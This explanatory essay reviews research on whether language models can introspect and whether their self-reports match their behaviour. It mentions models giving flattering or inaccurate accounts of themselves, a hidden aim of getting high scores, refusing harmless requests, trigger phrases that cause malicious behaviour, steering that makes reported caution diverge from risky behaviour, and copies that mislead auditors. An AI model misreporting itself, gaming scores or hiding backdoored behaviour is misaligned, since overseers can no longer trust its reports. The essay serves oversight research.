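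Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. That judgement depends partly on how likely one thought introspection was beforehand. Shiller assumes that current training is unlikely to produce it, and so favours an explanation without introspection when explanations with and without it both fit the data. Someone who had thought introspection likely could remain undecided after seeing the same results.

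Evidence is most lacking for the largest closed models. Outsiders can chat with Claude, but they can't add a vector to its activations, so only its developer can repeat the original experiment on it. Shiller considers these models the most plausible candidates for real introspection. But open models show similar effects that have other explanations, so Shiller argues that researchers with access to closed models now have to show that theirs are different.

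### What defenders can say

Defenders can answer that a general sense of irregularity doesn't explain everything. If a model could detect only that something was wrong, its answers would contain no information about what had been injected. Kulveit and colleagues tested nine concepts and found that the model's guesses gave 0.61 bits of information about the right one, or 1.05 bits when the prompt included the explanation of introspection. Perfect guesses would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this rules out generic noise. It does so for naming the concept, but not necessarily for detecting the injection, since Macar and colleagues found that the two are largely separate.

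The forced-reply test is harder for sceptics to explain. If models reacted only to irregularity, tampering should make them more likely to say that something had gone wrong. Injecting "bread" before the forced reply made Opus 4.1 less likely to say so, and the effect depended on the injected concept matching the forced word. Sceptics can still point to the distorted context, but they then need a separate explanation for each experiment.

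Other evidence suggests that models keep some of their internal states available for reporting. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a set of representations that a model can report, adjust on request and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If this is right, a reporting component would need to read only this set rather than the whole network. It would also explain why models can report some things about themselves and not others.

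The best reply, though, is to accept much of the critique. Lindsey's definition requires only that a model register some property of its own state, "such as the fact that it was unusual given the context", not that it know someone had tampered with it. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models do this. A model that can tell when its processing has become unusual would be useful to an overseer even if it couldn't name the cause.

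Researchers still disagree about whether the model represents its state as unusual or merely reacts to it. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to test, since researchers have already found the evidence carriers and gates in it and run the gaslight trials on it. If a strange prompt suppresses the gates through the same evidence carriers as an injection does, the circuit is a general anomaly detector. If injections have their own evidence carriers, the model has the information needed to distinguish them from strange prompts, and its failure to do so would be a failure of reporting.

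## When the report and the behaviour come apart

In a 2026 forum comment, the AI researcher Nick Merrill suggested that if a model could introspect perfectly, developers would need to align only the part that introspects. They would make that part's aims match what people want, and it could then "clean up the rest". Merrill offered this as an extreme case and compared the part to the human prefrontal cortex.

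The idea is attractive because checking an adapter or a few layers would be much less work than checking a network with hundreds of billions of weights. But it assumes that developers can find the part, and that the part has access to everything relevant, reports truthfully, and can change what it finds. If any of these assumptions is false, the rest of the network still needs aligning.

### Finding the part

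Someone replying to Merrill's comment asked how anyone would identify the introspecting part or train it separately. A model that hasn't been trained to introspect may have no single part that does it. Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts and found that noticing an injection and naming the concept relied mostly on different mechanisms. Vogel found in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025) that the last layers of one open model also seem to suppress such reports. Aligning the layers that notice a problem therefore wouldn't be enough.

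Developers can avoid the search by adding the reporting component themselves, as an adapter or an extra head, because they then know exactly which weights they added. However, the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues reduced to a single fixed vector still elicited correct reports from some models, so the content of those reports must have come from the network. Aligning such an adapter would therefore not align the source of its reports.

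### What the part would have to know

Current models lack even basic information about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. Variengien omitted the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, where chat services normally state the answer. The models could name their family but not their version, or whether they were among the family's larger or smaller models.

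They also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much less capable Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of AI ability. Variengien then let models search the web and test themselves by writing code, but their estimates barely changed. Most of that small change came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. Variengien describes these as quick experiments. If the results hold up, they suggest that models learn little about themselves from the many hard tasks they solve in training, and rely more on descriptions of older models in their training text.

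Models predict their own behaviour better when given records of how they have behaved, but another model given the same records predicts it better still. Blandfort and Pawar showed models how they had behaved in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.19, compared with 0.04 without the records. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records about each model, reached 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53, but this method requires measuring those models in the situations being predicted. The most capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

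A component that reads activations is also limited because activations depend on the current prompt. If a model misbehaves only after a certain phrase, its weights always encode that behaviour, but its activations may show little sign of it until the phrase appears. Adapters can sometimes reveal the behaviour in advance, but they usually can't identify the phrase. It's also unclear how well models detect changes to their activations.

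### Agreement within one conversation

The most direct way to test whether self-reports are true is to compare them with behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* did this with 11 models and four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Earlier studies had mostly used questionnaires about broad personality traits, which rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20 even in people. This study also asked about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

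The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. They checked whether a model that reported more of a tendency in one condition also showed more of it in its behaviour. The table shows the correlations between behaviour and stated intentions, or stated attitudes in the case of honesty.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
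|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the self-report and the task were in the same conversation, the models' self-reports on the first three tasks predicted their behaviour about as well as people's self-reports do. But a report can influence behaviour later in the same conversation, which seems to explain the result for sycophancy. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in the two settings was uncorrelated (−0.02).

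The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. On implicit bias, the models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

Changing a random seed or a temperature may not give a model different dispositions to report, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 written characters for the models to play. Their self-reports became more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but no model regained the lost agreement between its self-reports and its behaviour. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a personality could therefore change how the chatbot describes itself without changing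 how it acts.

### Questions written for language models

Perhaps questionnaires designed for people measure the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 questions about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent and grouped into five traits.

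Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09, so a model can evidently describe itself consistently and still be wrong. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The only sizeable correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

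Three language models also rated the responses. Their ratings of how responsive a model was to the user correlated with the self-descriptions at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. The difference is only just statistically significant and is one of many comparisons, so it needs replication. If it is real, a developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges would trust the self-reports too much.

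*AgentHabit* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. It compared how 14 models usually carry out everyday tasks with their answers to multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of their conduct, such as what they do when they can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. The models chose their actual most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Their answers therefore contain some information about their behaviour, though a model could do better than chance just by knowing how AI agents usually behave.

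### Separate directions for saying and doing

A questionnaire and a task are different prompts, so a mismatch might mean only that they put the model in different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, addressed this by making the same change to a model's activations in both settings. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one task the model chose how many cards to flip, and in the other how many times to pump a balloon. Each extra flip or pump could earn more but risked a loss.

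The researchers made steering vectors from several sources and compared their effects with those of random vectors. Vectors based on descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types changed the self-report in 31 of 40 tests but the behaviour in none of 40. Vectors based on the model's own risky and cautious choices changed the behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the self-report.

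Vectors based on task instructions, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both the report and the behaviour. But much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues, especially a general push towards larger quantities. When the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32% of that effect remained.

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports, so the researchers could combine them with little interference. If $\hat{b}$ is a vector that changes behaviour and $\hat{r}$ is one that changes the report, both scaled to length 1, the combination is

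$$v = \text{normalise}\left[(1-\beta)\,\hat{b} + s\beta\,\hat{r}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the balance between the two and $s$ is either 1 or −1. If the vectors are at right angles and $\beta = 0.5$, $v$ contains about 0.71 of each. Changing $s$ to −1 reverses the push on the report but does not change the push on behaviour.

Report and behaviour moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with $s = 1$, but in opposite directions in 77% of cases with $s = -1$. That second figure was at least 69% for every model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make its self-report more cautious while making its behaviour riskier. Kocielnik and colleagues call self-report "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior".

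The steering results show that report and behaviour can move separately, but fine-tuning may still find a direction that moves them together. The results therefore need not conflict with the lottery experiments, in which fine-tuning added what amounted to one steering vector and the model both took more risks and called itself risk-seeking. The combined vector is also a single vector that changes both. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a link that is weak to begin with.

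The study covers one trait in fairly small models. It shows that researchers can make a model's reports diverge from its behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal use. The result still undermines Merrill's proposal, at least for these models, because correcting what a model says about risk could leave its risk-taking unchanged.

### Learning what the checkers expect

A component could have access to everything the network knows and still learn to report something else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this problem using a model that watches video of recent events and answers questions about what will happen next. Suppose the model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice. Developers want a component that states this prediction in plain language, but they can train it only on questions that people have answered. A component that predicts what those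 people would say would fit the training data just as well.

A component that reports honestly and one that predicts people's answers will differ only when the people are wrong, for example because someone is deceiving them. An honest report would be most valuable in these cases. If the people also make mistakes in the training data, the component that predicts their answers will fit the data better than the honest one.

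Predicting people's answers may also be simpler than answering honestly. A model of the world already includes a model of people, so the predicting component only has to look up what they would say. An honest component needs its own rules for putting all the model's knowledge into words. In Christiano's illustration, that knowledge takes $N$ bits to specify in either case, the honest component takes another 10,000, and the predicting component takes only another 1,000. A training process biased towards simpler solutions would therefore favour the predicting component by 9,000 bits.

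Christiano sketched a remedy in which the model has both components and learns in two stages. The first stage specifies the components and half of the model's knowledge, at a cost of $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. The second fills in the rest, including the facts about how people answer, on the condition that the two components agree on the training questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ ways of filling in the rest meets this condition, the condition itself supplies 10,000 bits, and the total is

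$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000$$

This equals what the wrong solution requires, so the honest component is no longer at a disadvantage. To favour the honest component, Christiano would add questions that people normally get wrong but can answer correctly with much more effort. Christiano doubted that the details would prove correct, and the training method would require solving a difficult optimisation problem.

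Some training methods for language models avoid part of this problem by taking their labels from measurements. If a model learns to predict which edits would change its answers, the correct label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But nobody can measure a hidden aim this way. One model that Shenoy and colleagues tested reported some of its habits but never the aim behind them, which was to get high scores. Their adapter's false reports may be a mild case of what Christiano described, since the adapter often reports the kinds of habit that researchers had implanted in the models it was trained on.

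### The character that answers

The "I" in a chat model's output usually refers to the assistant character, but the network can also behave in ways that don't belong to that character. For example, if a secret phrase makes a model behave maliciously, the assistant's description of itself as helpful may be accurate for every conversation without the phrase. The description can be honest even if the character has no information about the network's other behaviour.

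The assistant's account also leaves out how the network produces the text. For example, Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud revealed nothing about the layers that produced the poem.

The format of a prompt can change how a model describes itself. Chat software uses a chat template, which surrounds each message with markers that show whose turn it is. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight open models with and without the template. With it, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer statements such as "I feel" than they did without it, although their weights were the same. In three of the models, Maczan also found a direction in the activations that increases or reduces the disclaimers. Researchers who ask models about their inner states therefore need to check whether the answers depend on the template.

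Self-descriptions also tend to be flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test questions. For academic ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves. A model's statement that it would never do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

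### Noticing a problem and correcting it

Even a complete and truthful report would change the model's behaviour only if it led to a correction. A component in the upper layers can affect only the layers above it and later tokens, because the lower layers have already done their computation for the current token.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can recover when steered towards topics unrelated to the user's request, such as cooking terms when the request was about organising closets. Smaller models kept writing about the wrong topic. In one case, a model started answering a mathematics question with text about body positions, then returned to the question without prompting.

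This looks like the kind of self-correction that Merrill's proposal needs, but a control experiment in which the researchers supplied the beginning of the response showed that it depends largely on the text already written. The model seems to detect the problem mostly by reading its own output. Recent text didn't fully explain how the model stayed on topic afterwards, so an internal process may contribute. Correcting a response partway through may be good enough in a chat, but it's too late if an AI agent has already deleted the wrong files.

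Models can also report an influence and still follow it, as gpt-oss-120b did when it wrote that it would adjust its answer to agree with the user. Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations can change when its behaviour changes, but for correction, the explanations have to change the behaviour. Li hopes to train models in which they do. The steering experiments suggest that this effect is weak in current models, at least for risk-taking.

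### Would an outside reader do better?

If self-reports are this unreliable, developers could instead train a separate copy of the model to read the original's activations. Some critics of introspection argue that such a copy must do at least as well as the original. It starts with the same weights, so it has the same concepts and any self-knowledge the original has. It should be able to learn to report whatever the original can, and further training could make it better. The original's own reports, by contrast, pass through the same process as all its other output, and that process may omit or distort things.

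The argument is correct about what is possible if the copy receives all the information the original has, because the copy could then repeat the original's report whenever it couldn't produce a better one. But existing readers often receive activations from only some layers or positions, so they may lack information the original could use. Training also doesn't always find the best solution a network could represent. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude several tools for reading activations, none helped it identify the causes of another model's mistakes.

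A copy may also be no more honest than the original. It may inherit a tendency to mislead auditors, and if people label its training data, it may learn to give the answers they expect.

Defenders of introspection argue that a network trained from the start to model itself might describe its states in its own concepts better than any outside reader people know how to train. Nobody has yet shown this. Li makes the more practical argument that anyone who can chat with a model can ask it a question, while an outside reader needs access to the activations. Li also expects that training a model to match short explanations of itself would make it more predictable, and that using the same network for behaviour and explanation would give people a way to control it. Training a separate copy has neither effect, because it leaves the original unchanged. But that can be an advantage, since training a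 model to describe itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to describe.

The evidence so far suggests that a good outside model can explain a model's internals as well as the model itself can. Llama 3 8B, for example, explained the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. An outside model is therefore the safer choice for an auditor with access to the weights, since it doesn't require trusting the output of the model under investigation, but users who can only chat with a model don't have this option.

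This disagreement is partly about which components belong to the system. If a developer sells the model and its reader as one product, the reader becomes a part that describes the whole, and the product is self-introspective in the broad sense. Critics reply that the word "introspection" becomes meaningless if it covers every attached tool.

### What a partial summary is good for

An unreliable report can still be useful if someone checks it, as with the drafts in speculative decoding. Checking a claim about a model's habits takes more work than checking a draft, but it's often much easier than discovering the habit.

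A model's self-reports can be used to flag models or conversations for closer inspection, and to generate hypotheses. If a model says that it favours one company's products, an auditor can swap the company names and compare its recommendations. The auditor loses only the time spent testing if the report is wrong, and may otherwise discover something they would never have thought of. For generating hypotheses, a report that lists five possible habits may be more useful than one that confidently names a single habit.

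How people ask also matters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* recommends collecting the report and the behaviour in separate conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking what capable AI agents in general would do, which is at least as accurate as asking a model about itself and less biased towards flattering answers. When the weights are available, Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest checking whether the directions that change the report overlap with those that change the behaviour.

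Reports may be most useful for screening large numbers of models fine-tuned from the same base, because developers can reuse one adapter for all of them. Suppose a company hosts 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which have a dangerous habit, and the screening flags 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 6 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so auditors could find most of the dangerous models by testing 105 instead of 1,000. But 4 of the 895 models that passed would still be dangerous. Passing would therefore lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.45%, which is too small a change to justify skipping other safety tests.
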